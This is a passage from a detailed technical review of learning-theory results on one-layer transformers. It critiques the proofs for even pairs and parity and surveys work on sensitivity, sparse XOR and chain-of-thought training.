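Theorem 4.1 of the paper extends these two steps to the whole first phase. It requires λ to be at least of order N², and η to be at most of order 1/N and of order λ^(−2/3). For every step t up to a t₀ of order 1/(ηN), it states the following:

- The token scores at the first position are positive and grow like ηt.
- All other token scores are negative and grow in size like η²t². The second position is below every later one by at least order η²t².
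- In accepted strings, the entry of W for the first token exceeds that of every other token by at least order η²t². In rejected strings, it is lower by at least as much.
- Among the other tokens, the second has the highest entry, by at least order η⁴t.

The powers of t differ because of feedback between the layers. The length-1 strings raise the first-position scores at a nearly constant rate, so these scores grow like t. The outputs grow with them, and the size of the outputs determines how fast the other token scores fall and how fast attention moves. Both rates are therefore proportional to t, so the total changes after t steps are of order t².

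The proof turns this into an induction over steps. It replaces g by its linear approximation, 1/2 − yT/4, and shows that the remaining error is negligible while ηt is small. The requirement on λ keeps attention close to uniform, so changes in W do not invalidate the calculation for u.

The hand calculation agrees with the theorem on most points. After t steps, it gives a first-position score of about ηt/4 and a gap in W of about η²t²(n − 1)/(64n²) for strings of length n. For long strings, this gap is of order η²t²/n. Huang and colleagues include the factor of 1/n in the bound in their appendix but omit it in the main text.

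The claim about the second token is wrong for the last token of a string. Of the four strings of length 3 that end in *a*, only *aba* and *bba* affect the entry of W for a *b* in second position, but all four affect the entry of the last token with itself. In the second step, the last token's entry therefore gains about η³/(128n³), twice as much as the second token's. The appendix counts strings as though every later token were in the middle. This error does not affect the rest of the argument, which depends only on comparing the first token with the second.

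The abstract's claim that attention "grows rapidly" in this phase is also debatable. Han and Ghoshdastidar cite the same result as a case of slow early attention learning, since η²t² is much smaller than ηt while ηt is small.

### Separable is not yet solved

The first phase makes the outputs of the attention layer linearly separable, meaning that some output layer classifies all of them correctly. One such layer gives a score of 1 to both first-position tokens, −1 to both second-position tokens and 0 to the rest. For strings of length 2 or more, its output is α₁ − α₂, the first token's attention weight minus the second's. By Theorem 4.1, this difference is positive for accepted strings and negative for rejected ones. For the strings a and b, the output is 1.

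Separability only requires α₁ and α₂ to differ in the right direction, by however small an amount. Huang and colleagues point out that the actual u at step t₀ may not separate the strings yet, and in the hand calculation it does not. For N = 6 and ηt₀ = 1/6, the first-position scores are about 0.04 and the second-position scores about −0.0002, while attention is almost uniform. Every output is therefore positive, and the model still accepts every string.

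### What the second-phase theorem states

If W stopped changing at t₀, the rest of training would be logistic regression on fixed, separable vectors. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues would then apply, so the direction of u would tend to the max-margin direction and the loss would fall like 1/t. But in joint training W keeps changing, which also changes the vectors that u has to separate. Huang and colleagues try to show that these changes are small enough to ignore for a certain time.

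Let u* be the shortest vector that gives every string an output of the right sign and of size at least 1, using the attention weights at t₀. The time limit is

T_end = (λ/2)^(2/3) / (ηN).

Between some step t₂ and T_end, the length of u is at least of order log t, the change in W since t₀ stays bounded, and the cosine of the angle between u and u* is at least

1 − (1/2) · (1/(6‖u*‖) − 1/‖u‖)².

The proof compares u with a vector that points in the direction of u* and is longer than u by C₀‖u*‖, where C₀ = 2 ln(4N) + 2. The loss at this comparison vector is no higher than at u. For a fixed W, the loss is convex in u, so the gradient step at u points at least partly towards the comparison vector. As u grows, the extra length becomes small relative to the length of u, and the steps line up with u*.

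The abstract by Huang and colleagues gives a rate of 1/t for the loss, both in the last revision of the preprint and in the conference proceedings, but Theorem 4.5 gives a bound of order N‖u*‖²/(η√t), which is a rate of 1/√t. The appendix also states 1/t at the start of its section on the second phase and then derives 1/√t. The slower rate comes from the constants in the proof, which guarantees that ‖u‖ is at least about (3/5)‖u*‖ log t, and that every output has the right sign and a size of at least (5/6)‖u‖/‖u*‖. Multiplying these gives outputs of size (1/2) log t, and exp(−(1/2) log t) is 1/√t. With frozen attention, both constants would be 1 and the rate would be 1/t. The faster rate may well hold for some version of joint training, but the paper does not prove it.

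The alignment result also does not show that u converges to the max-margin direction. As ‖u‖ grows, the lower bound on the cosine tends to 1 − 1/(72‖u*‖²), not to 1. The strings a and b alone force ‖u*‖ to be at least √2, so the limiting bound allows an angle of at most about 7 degrees between u and the max-margin direction. This is close enough for classification, because the bound preserves at least five sixths of the maximum margin. The theorem also covers training only up to T_end.

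The powers of η are also inconsistent. Inserting T_end into the bound of Theorem 4.5 gives a loss proportional to η^(−1/2) λ^(−1/3), but the paper prints η^(1/2) λ^(−1/3). Under the printed formula, a smaller learning rate would improve the guarantee at T_end, whereas under the theorem it makes the guarantee worse. The paper then concludes that λ of order η^(2/3)/ε³ suffices for a loss of ε, although solving its printed formula for λ gives η^(3/2)/ε³. The full manuscript with the appendix contains the same mismatches. They look like algebra slips and, on their own, would be easy to repair.

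### Why the loss bound fails for large λ

A more serious problem is that the paper treats ‖u*‖ as a constant when it simplifies the loss bound, though ‖u*‖ depends on λ. A larger λ makes attention more uniform at t₀, and more uniform attention requires a longer u to separate accepted strings from rejected ones.

The case N = 2 shows how large the effect is. Suppose the first token has an attention weight of 1/2 + δ in aa and bb, and 1/2 − δ in ab and ba. The max-margin solution then assigns a score of 1/(2δ) to first-position tokens and −1/(2δ) to second-position tokens, and ‖u*‖ = 1/δ. The theorem requires λ of order N² and ηt₀ of order 1/N. If we take these orders as exact values, then λ = 4 and ηt₀ = 1/2, and the hand calculation gives δ ≈ 0.00006. ‖u*‖ is therefore about 16,000, and it doubles when λ doubles.

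In general, ‖u*‖ grows at least in proportion to λ. The loss bound contains ‖u*‖², so for large λ the bound increases with λ and exceeds the initial loss at every step up to T_end, which makes it uninformative.

Estimates in the appendix imply that the loss itself stays large up to T_end, not just the bound on it. Uniform attention forces T(aa) + T(bb) to equal T(ab) + T(ba), which makes even pairs unsolvable. If attention is close to uniform, the two sums can differ by at most 4‖u‖‖W‖/λ. Huang and colleagues show that, up to T_end, ‖u‖ is at most (λ/2)^(2/3) and W has moved by at most (λ/2)^(4/3)/λ since t₀. The product of these two bounds, divided by λ, is exactly 1/4, so the sums can differ by at most 1, plus a term from the part of W learned before t₀ that vanishes for large λ.

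So the average of yT over the four strings of length 2 is at most about 1/4 when λ is large, for as long as the theorem applies. Because the logistic loss is convex, the average loss on these strings is at least ln(1 + e^(−1/4)) ≈ 0.58, compared with 0.69 before training. Huang and colleagues' estimates therefore imply that the loss stays above a fixed positive value up to T_end, however large λ is, although they write that a sufficiently large λ makes it arbitrarily small.

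A related problem is that, for large λ, the starting point t₂ of the second phase comes after T_end, so the second-phase theorem applies to no steps. In the proof, t₂ grows exponentially with a power of ‖u*‖, while T_end grows only like λ^(2/3) for a fixed η. Even with the smallest η the theorem would normally need, T_end is polynomial in λ.

The estimate for the drift of W calls for the same caution. The theorem states that W changes by a bounded amount after t₀, but the estimate, (λ/2)^(4/3)/λ, grows like λ^(1/3). Divided by λ, this is still a small change in the attention weights. But what W learned in the first phase is even smaller, with a norm of at most order 1/N, so the estimate does not rule out that the later drift outweighs it.

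A simple repair would be to freeze W at t₀. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues would then give full alignment with u* and a loss of order 1/t, with no time limit. But this would be layer-wise training, and the paper's main aim is to analyze joint training. It would also be very slow. In the example with N = 2, u must reach a length of about 16,000 before every output can reach a size of 1. Since u can grow by at most ηN per step, that takes at least 80,000 steps at η = 0.1.

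### The experiments

The main experiment uses N = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 2, and switches the learning rate at step 100. Huang and colleagues report that the loss falls quickly towards its minimum. The score at the first position rises, while those at the second and third fall. In strings of length 3, the first token gains attention in accepted strings and loses it in rejected ones. From around step 600, the length of u grows logarithmically.

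All of this fits the qualitative picture, but the settings are far from those of the theorem. With N = 6, the theorem requires λ of order 36. By the theorem, the first phase should also end at a step of order 1/(ηN), which is about 2 here, but the switch comes at step 100. The formula for T_end gives less than two steps. The theorem does not specify the constants in its conditions, so we cannot say that the experiment strictly violates them, but nearly all of the run comes after the period the proof covers.

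The experiment probably succeeds because a small λ and a long first phase let W change attention substantially, which removes the obstacle from near-uniform attention. It is evidence that joint training solves even pairs, but much weaker evidence that it does so for the reasons in the second half of the proof.

Huang and colleagues found similar dynamics with λ = 10 and λ = 18 (half of N²). In another run, they kept the learning rate constant and still saw two phases. This is only partial evidence that the schedule doesn't create the second phase, because they used λ = 2, where the switch only halves the learning rate of W. A constant-rate run with λ = 18, where the switch divides that rate by 18, would be a better test.

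The plots show the loss, the token scores and the attention scores, but not the angle between u and u*, so the max-margin claim has no direct experimental support here. Attention may also not stay fixed in a longer run, since in the simpler model of Varre and colleagues it does not settle until one token has all the weight.

The authors also trained nanoGPT, a small language model with 4 layers, 4 heads and 128-dimensional embeddings, on Shakespeare's text, and they again report two-phase dynamics. But a fast phase followed by a slow one is common in training and can have many causes, so this result does not show that the mechanism found in even pairs is at work in the four-layer model.

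### Unseen and longer strings

The theorems are about fitting the correct labels for all strings of up to N symbols. The proof relies on exact cancellation, so it does not carry over directly to a random sample of these strings. With m sampled strings of each length, the first step leaves random imbalances of order η/√m in the token scores for a given length, while the useful signal at the later positions is only of order η² in the second step. For that signal to stand out so early, the sample would need more than about 1/η² strings of each length. Training may well recover from a noisy start, but showing this would need a different proof.

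The model fails on strings longer than N. Attention in a string of length n depends on the entries of W that belong to a last token in position n. If n is greater than N, no training string has a token there, so these entries are still zero and attention is uniform. Since token scores depend only on position, the output is the same for every string of that length. A model trained with N = 6 gives the same answer to all 128 strings of length 7, and half of these answers are wrong.

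Gaps within the training range have the same effect. If the model were trained on strings of lengths 1 to 4 and 6, the entries of W for a last token in position 5 would stay at zero, and the model would give the same answer to every string of length 5. The separate coordinates make the mathematics tractable, but they also make the model learn a separate comparison for each length instead of the general rule that the first and last symbols should match. This model therefore cannot explain why the transformers of Butoi and colleagues did so well on longer strings. It does provide a comparison of two symbols at a fixed length, which Huang and colleagues reuse for parity with a chain of thought.

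## Why is parity hard to learn from the answer alone?

Transformers trained only on strings and their labels usually fail to learn parity on long strings, though they can learn even pairs. One reason is that the gradient carries almost no information about which symbols matter. A separate reason is that the weights that compute parity on long strings are fragile.

### What the gradient measures

Suppose all eight strings of length 3 are equally likely. The parity of a set of positions is +1 if those positions contain an even number of b's, and −1 otherwise.

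| String | Label (all three positions) | Parity of positions 1 and 2 | Parity of position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| aab | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| aba | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| abb | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| baa | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| bab | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| bba | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| bbb | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Of the four strings that start with *a*, two belong to the language and two do not, and the same is true if we fix any other single symbol. Fixing two symbols doesn't help either, since *aaa* belongs and *aab* does not. Each of the last two columns agrees with the label on four of the eight strings, which is no better than guessing.

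This defeats gradient descent because it learns from averages. With the logistic loss, the slope of the loss on a string X with respect to a weight θ is

½ (tanh(T(X)/2) − y) · ∂T(X)/∂θ.

The label y appears only in the product y · ∂T(X)/∂θ. A training step therefore depends on the task only through an average of this product, which measures how strongly the label correlates with ∂T(X)/∂θ, a function of the string.

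When the label is the parity of an unknown set of positions, strings of length n allow 2ⁿ possible sets, and any two of their parities are uncorrelated, as in the table. If a function has an average square of 1, its squared correlations with all these parities add up to 1, so they average 1/2ⁿ. For n = 30, a typical correlation is about 1 in 33,000. An average over m random strings has an error of about 1/√m, so detecting a correlation this small would take around a billion strings, which is about how many strings of that length exist.

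Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah made this argument about gradients in 2017, but the idea is older. Kearns showed in 1998 that any algorithm that learns only from such averages needs exponentially many of them in the worst case, as Paren (2026) recounts in *Sometimes less is more*.

The argument has two gaps. First, it assumes uniformly random symbols. If each symbol is an *a* with probability 0.6, then 52% of the length-3 strings that start with *a* belong to the language, against 48% of those that start with *b*, and gradient descent can use this correlation. Second, the argument averages over many possible targets, whereas full parity is a single function for each length. A network's initial weights could in principle make that one function easy to learn. Paren, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) closed the second gap for networks with one hidden layer by proving that training fails on individual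 parities.

Even pairs has the same cancellation, but the strings *a* and *b* broke it in the setup of Huang and colleagues. Learning was also easier for their model because the last token determines the attention, so the model had to find only one of the two relevant positions.

### Sensitivity and sharp minima

The sensitivity of a language at a string is the number of positions where changing the symbol changes the label. Parity has sensitivity n at every string of length n, while even pairs has sensitivity 2 however long the string is. Majority, the language of strings with more b's than a's, has sensitivity zero at most strings and high sensitivity only where the counts are nearly equal, so its average sensitivity grows like √n.

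High sensitivity is hard to achieve with attention because attention takes averages. If attention is spread over n tokens, changing one of them moves the average by about 1/n. A transformer that computes parity has to turn that small difference into a change of sign every time. Layer normalization can amplify the difference because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If that standard deviation is about 1/n, the division multiplies differences by about n. But the standard deviation stays this small only if the weights are set very precisely, and a slight change in them removes most of the amplification.

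Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about sharpness. They move all the weights a tiny distance in a random direction and measure the average squared change in the output. For a transformer with outputs of ±1, they prove that on very long strings this change is at least

(average sensitivity)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the embedding dimension).

For parity the first term is 1, which is the squared error of a model that always outputs zero. Arbitrarily small errors in the weights therefore ruin the solution once strings are long enough. For even pairs the first term is 2/n, so the theorem gives no obstacle.

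The experiments are consistent with this at short lengths. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of a single length between 4 and 30, with ten random starts each. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and for the language of strings with a given first symbol, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on parity at length 25, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. These runs also show that training can fit parity at a fixed, moderate length, though Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that did not converge. Their theorem describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it, so it makes failure plausible but does not prove it.

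The same reasoning predicts how transformers label strings they weren't trained on. Hahn and Rofin drew random functions on strings of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, and used them to label the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the gap was larger for smaller training sets. This repeated a 2023 finding by Bhattamishra and colleagues. Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, some with the true labels and some with the completed ones. The transformers trained on the completed labels reached flatter minima, as the theory predicts.

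Kövér and colleagues compared random transformers with uniformly random functions. On long strings, a uniformly random function has at least one completely insensitive string with a probability of about 63%, whereas for a random transformer the probability is 1. The bias toward insensitivity therefore comes from the architecture rather than from choosing a function at random. In their experiments, the bias also survived training, and transformers trained on parity never reached the sensitivities it requires.

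Sensitivity explains why full parity is hard to learn, even though every position matters and none has to be singled out. It explains little about a parity of 2 positions among 1,000, which has a sensitivity of only 2. The difficulty in that case is finding the two positions, and the gradient argument applies.

### Can a transformer compute parity in one pass?

Some papers say that transformers cannot recognize parity and others construct one that does. They are talking about different models.

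The reference model of this theory cannot compute parity. Its output has the same sign as a sum with one term per position, because the softmax only divides this sum by a positive number. For strings that end in *a*, each term depends only on the symbol at its position, so the sums for aaa and bba together equal the sums for aba and baa together. Parity requires the first two sums to be positive and the other two negative, which contradicts this equality. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* extends this result to every one-layer transformer, with any number of heads and a feedforward network on top. The average sensitivity of such a model grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, but parity has average sensitivity n.

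Two layers are enough. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, give explicit weights, which work as follows for a string with k b's:

1. The first attention layer spreads its attention evenly and so computes k/n, where n counts the symbols and one extra token at position 0.
2. Each position i compares k/n with its own position code, i/n. A small feedforward network there outputs 1/n if i = k and zero otherwise.
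3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

For abba, k is 2, so the construction marks position 2 and gives a negative result, which means the number of b's is even. It is correct at every length, but for even n its output has size at most 2/n², so on a string of 99 symbols the model gives the right answer a probability of only about 50.01%.

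Hahn proved in 2020 that if all parts of a softmax transformer respond smoothly to their inputs, changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the output by at most order 1/n. The transformer can therefore still answer correctly on long strings, but not confidently. Layer normalization escapes this limit only if ε, the constant that prevents division by zero, is set to zero.

| Model | Parity at every length? | Source |
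|---|---|---|
| Each position attends to exactly one other, fixed depth | No | Hahn (2020) |
| Softmax attention, smooth components | Not with fixed confidence | Hahn (2020) |
| One softmax layer | No | *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* |
| Two softmax layers, position code i/n | Yes, and confidently if ε = 0 | Chiang and Cholak |
| Four softmax layers, no layer normalization, position code independent of n | Yes | *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* |

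The four-layer model puts nearly all its attention on position k and uses the information there to determine whether k is even. It produces high-confidence outputs without layer normalization because its position codes grow like powers of the position, including the tenth power, and Hahn's bound grows with them.

Kövér and colleagues prove that, with ε above zero, a transformer with bounded weights cannot confidently recognize any language on long strings if changing a single symbol can ever change the label. This applies even to the language of strings that start with *b*, which transformers learn well at moderate lengths.

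Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity, but they could not train one to learn it, even with the same depth, number of heads and position codes. When they varied the one weight that computes k/n in their construction, the loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent would struggle to recover the right value even when started close to it.

### Sparse XOR

Training can succeed when only a few positions matter. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) studies the case k = 2, where the label is +1 if two unknown positions i and j hold different symbols. If the symbols are ±1, the label is −xᵢxⱼ.

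The model has one attention layer with two heads. Every position has a fixed random unit vector in m dimensions, and each head has a trained query vector. A position's attention score is the inner product of its vector and the head's query vector, so it doesn't depend on the symbol at that position. Each head outputs an attention-weighted average of the symbols, and the model's prediction is minus the product of the two averages. If one head puts all its weight on position i and the other on position j, the prediction is exactly right.

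At the start, each head gives every position a weight of about 1/n. The gradient moving a head towards position i is proportional to the head's own weight on i times the other head's weight on j, so it is of order 1/n². The gradient towards irrelevant positions is smaller by a factor of order √(log n / m). Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that, with high probability over the random start, one gradient step on the population loss brings the loss on every input to at most a constant times a negative power of n. The result holds if m is at least (log n)⁴ and the learning rate is at least m^(3/2) n², which is at least about 95 million for n = 100. In their experiments with a learning rate of 2, the heads' attention shifted to the two positions gradually.

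The proof requires the two query vectors to start as exact opposites. If they started equal, both heads would receive the same gradient and stay identical, so the prediction would be the negative of a square and could never be positive. With opposite vectors, if the first head attends slightly more to i than to j, the second does the reverse, and the gradient step amplifies both differences.

The model trains only 2m numbers, which grow like a power of log n, whereas a fully connected feedforward network needs at least on the order of n because each input has its own weights. This advantage is asymptotic. With natural logarithms, (log n)⁴ is larger than n until n reaches about 5,500, although in the experiments fewer than 100 dimensions were often enough for strings of up to 512 symbols. The comparison also somewhat favors the transformer, which has the multiplication built in and only has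 to find the positions. Its guarantee for finite data requires about m n⁴ examples, far more than the known guarantees for feedforward networks, though in the experiments the number needed grew only about linearly with n.

Larger k makes initialization harder, because two vectors can point in opposite directions but three cannot all be opposite to one another. Han and Ghoshdastidar expect that more heads may be necessary to give each relevant position a head that prefers it, and a fixed product of all the heads would then give the wrong output. The gradient also weakens as k grows. In a product of k heads with uniform attention, the gradient towards a relevant position is of order 1/nᵏ, or 10⁻¹⁰ for n = 100 and k = 5.

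For k = 3, there are experiments but no proof. A model with three heads and a built-in product learned quickly at n = 40 and n = 100, even without a special initialization. A model with six heads that had to learn its output layer succeeded in some runs at n = 40, but at n = 100 only with the largest embedding tested, 90 dimensions. The built-in product therefore seems to be much of the reason sparse XOR was easy to learn.

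### Parity of half the bits

In experiments from October 2026, Paren tested a much harder case, in which the label is the parity of a random half of the bits. Paren compared a small, three-block GPT-style transformer with a three-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feedforward network. In the main setup, both trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 256 strings, and Paren averaged the results over at least five runs.

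Both models learned the parity of 8 bits among 16 from 8,000 training strings, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. They labelled new strings perfectly, so they had found the rule and not just memorized examples. With ten times as much data, the MLP learned parity at 22 bits, but the transformer's test accuracy at 16 bits fell from 100% to 74%. When every batch consisted of fresh strings, the transformer stayed at chance from 12 bits on.

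The transformer's results at 18 bits show why. In the last column, Paren raised the number of steps in proportion to the data, so that the model trained on each string about 320 times.

| Training strings | Train / test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Train / test accuracy, steps scaled with data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% |
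| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| 240,000 | – | 100% / 100% |
| Fresh strings only | 50% / 50% | – |

With little data the transformer memorizes, and with a lot of data and a fixed number of steps it fails to fit the training set. Longer training solves this at 18 bits. The two results for 8,000 strings come from the same number of steps, so the difference between 76% and 71% roughly shows the random variation. At 22 bits, however, more varied data still slowed learning. Training accuracy was 90% with 24,000 strings but 77% with 240,000 strings and ten times as many steps.

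The gradient argument suggests one reason. On a small, fixed sample the labels do not cancel exactly, and the same accidental correlations push the weights in the same directions at every pass. With fresh strings, these correlations average out. Paren cites related work that attributes faster learning on small data sets to such sampling biases, but does not identify the mechanism in these experiments. Its results with a simple curriculum are consistent with this explanation. Of the schedules Paren tried with 80,000 strings, the best used a tenth of them for 90% of the steps and the full set for the rest.

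Paren also added noise, so that the label matched the parity in only 60% to 90% of the examples. The transformer did relatively better here, as it was affected less by noise and more by the number of bits, while the MLP often memorized the wrong labels. One would expect this from a stronger preference for simple functions. The same preference hurts when a simple but unreliable clue competes with a complex, reliable one. Paren combined five short parities, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, neither model learned to use the reliable parity once it had 14 bits, and in most cases 10 bits were already too many.

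The comparison between the architectures is rough because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at equal width settings, and the two models used different learning rates and regularization. Still, with fresh strings, an MLP with about 2,000 parameters reliably learned parities of up to 18 bits, while a transformer with about 40,000 had trouble with 8 bits. Paren notes that this differs from what the asymptotic theory might suggest. It doesn't contradict the theorem on sparse XOR, which concerns a very long string with two relevant positions and a model with the right output rule built in. In these experiments, half the bits were relevant and the model had to learn the output rule.

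## How do intermediate steps make parity learnable?

Training on answers alone fails for parity because no small group of symbols gives any information about the answer. A chain of thought removes this obstacle by having the model write out intermediate results and then read them as further input. Each result can be the parity of the symbols counted so far, so it depends on only two symbols, the previous result and one new symbol from the string. The model can combine them with the same rule as for even pairs, writing *a* if they match and *b* if they differ.

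### Parity from a model trained on even pairs

Huang and colleagues use this rule to solve parity with a model that has trained only on even pairs. The model checks whether the first and last symbols of a string match. A simple outer procedure appends *a* if the model accepts and *b* if it rejects, drops the first symbol, and calls the model again. For a string of n symbols it makes n − 1 calls, and the last appended symbol is the answer, with *a* meaning even. On abb, this gives:

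1. The model reads abb. The first and last symbols differ, so the procedure appends *b* and drops the *a*, which leaves bbb.
2. The model reads bbb. The first and last symbols match, so the procedure appends *a* and stops.

The answer is "even", which is correct because abb contains two b's. The last symbol of the current string always holds the running parity. It starts as the parity of the original last symbol, and each call adds the string's first symbol to it.

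Dropping the first symbol keeps the string at n symbols, which matters because the one-layer model learns a separate comparison for each length. The model performs only the comparison, and people wrote the loop that repeats it. This method therefore shows that parity reduces to even pairs, but not that a model learns the reduction through training.

The loop also magnifies errors, because one wrong comparison flips the final answer. Butoi and colleagues' transformers averaged 99% accuracy on even pairs. If a model with that accuracy made independent errors, 99 comparisons in a row would give the right parity of a 100-symbol string only 57% of the time. The one-layer model avoids this problem because its output depends only on a string's length and whether the string belongs to the language. It therefore makes no errors at a length it has learned.

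### Training on the chain

In their second approach, Huang and colleagues train the one-layer model on the chain itself. The model now keeps the whole string and only appends. At step t, it compares the last symbol with the symbol in position t and appends *a* if they match or *b* if they differ. For *abb*, it first compares the last symbol with the first and appends *b*. It then compares the last symbol of *abbb* with the second and appends *a*. Training uses teacher forcing, which means that the model is trained on each step using inputs with correct earlier steps, not its own output. Here the training set for each step contains every string of the relevant length, labelled by whether the two symbols match.

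When Huang and colleagues trained on this loss alone, the gradient vanished. They fixed this by adding a second loss, computed on all strings shorter than the original input, which are labeled by the even pairs rule. They say this loss guides the output layer in a useful direction early in training, but their calculation of the first training step allows a more exact explanation.

As in even pairs, the contributions of all strings with two or more symbols cancel at zero initialization, so only the strings *a* and *b* can start training. The even pairs loss adds these two strings, which are missing from the chain loss.

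The first-position scores then become positive and the others slightly negative, so the model needs different attention patterns for the first step of the chain and the later ones. In the first step, as in even pairs, it should attend to the first symbol if it matches the last. In later steps, the compared symbol has a low token score, and the model should attend to it when it does *not* match, to push the output below zero. A hand calculation of the second training step confirms this. For a string of length n, the entry of W for a mismatch rises by about η²/(32n²), and the entry for a match falls by the same amount. This change is n − 1 times smaller than the corresponding change in even pairs, so learning starts more slowly for the later steps of the chain. The paper's appendix gives a larger order, η²/n, but the expression it derives this from works out to the smaller value.

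The guarantee has the same form as for even pairs, with a loss bound of order 1/√t. The appendix omits the second phase because the argument is the same as for even pairs, so the same objections apply. In the experiment, which used strings of four symbols and λ = 2, the loss did fall quickly towards its minimum.

### Finding the right positions

In the setup of Huang and colleagues, every symbol affects the parity, and the position to compare at each step is the same for every string. In sparse parity, the model also has to find which k of the d positions matter. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a single gradient step can be enough to find them if training supplies the intermediate results.

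When the symbols are written as +1 and −1, parity is the product of the k relevant symbols, and a binary tree computes it by multiplying two values at a time. For k = 8, the first level contains the products of four pairs of relevant symbols, the second level combines these into two products, and the third gives the answer. The loss is the squared error over all k − 1 results.

In their one-layer transformer, only the attention matrix W is trained, and the attention scores it produces depend only on positions. The value matrix is fixed and passes the symbols through unchanged. The feedforward function φ is also fixed, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1, so if the attention layer averages two symbols, φ returns their product. Because this builds the two-symbol parity rule into the model, training only has to determine which positions to attend to.

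When attention is spread evenly, the gradient towards position j for a result r contains the average of r · xⱼ · xᵢ over the training strings for each other position i. If r is the product of xᵢ and xⱼ, then r · xⱼ · xᵢ is +1 on every string. For any other pair, the average is close to zero, about 0.003 in size on 100,000 random strings. The gradient is therefore of order 1/d² for the two correct positions and smaller for all others, for any k. Without intermediate results, the gradient towards a relevant position in a product of k heads was of order 1/dᵏ.

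The theorem requires on the order of d^(2+ε) training strings, for some ε > 0, and a learning rate of order d^(2+ε/16). After one gradient step, the error on new strings is at most of order d^(−ε/8). This guarantee is for very large d, because the gradient step raises the right attention scores by an amount of order d^(ε/16), which must exceed ln d before attention concentrates. For ε = 1, and ignoring constants, d must pass about 10²⁹. The proven advantage over training without intermediate steps is also modest for realistic amounts of data. Even with d^(11+ε) strings, the lower bound for training without them is only about d^(ε/4) gradient steps, and it is proven for a setting where an adversary can perturb the gradients slightly.

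The experiments are more encouraging. Kim and Suzuki trained on 100,000 strings of 64 bits with ordinary, small learning rates. When the parity depended on 32 of the bits, a model trained only on answers had the same loss as always outputting zero, while the teacher-forced model solved the task. A third model was trained on the intermediate results but had to read its own earlier output. It improved on the early steps but never did better than chance on the final answer, and its training eventually became unstable.

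To handle this last case, they add a filter. The model also processes random unlabelled strings, and if a result from the previous level is nearly always −1 on them, the filter sets everything that depends on that result to zero. Later levels therefore start learning only once earlier ones work. With this filter, and with weights rounded to whole numbers after each training step, they prove that log₂ k training steps are enough, one for each level of the tree.

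### Fewer samples

In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) measure the benefit in training examples instead of gradient steps. Each step of their chain adds one relevant symbol to the running parity. If the relevant positions are 1, 2 and 4, the input 01010 has the chain 0, 1, 0. They train the attention matrix and the first layer of the feedforward network, and freeze the random token embeddings and the network's output weights. Their model therefore has to learn the parity rule as well as the positions.

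The proof has three steps:

1. The feedforward network picks up a correlation with the relevant symbol. If the current result is 0, the next result equals that symbol, and if it is 1, the next result is the opposite. Once the current result is known, a single symbol therefore predicts the next one. The starting weights make different neurons respond to different positions and values, so the network can use both cases.
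2. This correlation gives the attention layer a gradient towards the relevant position, and nearly all the attention moves there.
3. The feedforward network learns the correct output from the two symbols it now receives.

For strings of n symbols, training takes a constant number of steps and roughly n examples, up to logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues object that analyzing three steps does not show that the whole training process converges. They are right that it does not show the loss converging, but accuracy is already perfect after the three steps.

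Wen and colleagues prove that training without the chain needs a number of examples exponential in k if the weights can hold less than about nk bits and training passes over the data only a constant number of times. The same model can represent the answer, but under these limits it cannot store enough information about past examples to determine which positions matter. The proofs that the model can represent the answer and that it learns from the chain both require k to lie between n/log⁵(n/δ) and n/log⁴(n/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With natural logarithms and δ = 0.1, a string of a million symbols could then have at most 14 relevant positions. The lower bound on the number of examples does not require k to be in this range.

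Their experiments with standard GPT-2-style transformers cover far more ordinary cases. On 100-bit strings, with fresh data at every step, models trained without a chain failed to learn parity within ten million examples when four or more bits were relevant. With a chain, a model with one layer and one head learned every case tested, from 20 to 100 relevant bits, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of relevant bits.

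Repeating the data narrows the gap between training with and without a chain, as the conditions of the lower bound suggest it should. With 6 relevant bits among 20, most of the models learned parity without a chain from 10,000 strings, given up to 1,000 passes. With a chain, they needed five passes. A larger model succeeded without a chain on 50,000 strings but failed on a million, which resembles Paren's finding that more varied data can slow learning.

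### Step rewards and fixed labels

So far, training has compared the model's output with a correct chain. Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own chains and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on the same one-layer model.

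They use the binary tree again and cover any function built by repeatedly applying a single two-symbol rule, including parity, AND and OR. As in Kim and Suzuki's model, only the position-based attention matrix is trained. For parity, the fixed feedforward function is ψ(z) = z², where z is the average of two symbols and ψ(z) is the probability that the next token is +1. Two equal symbols average to ±1, so the model writes +1 with certainty. Two different symbols average to zero, so it writes −1.

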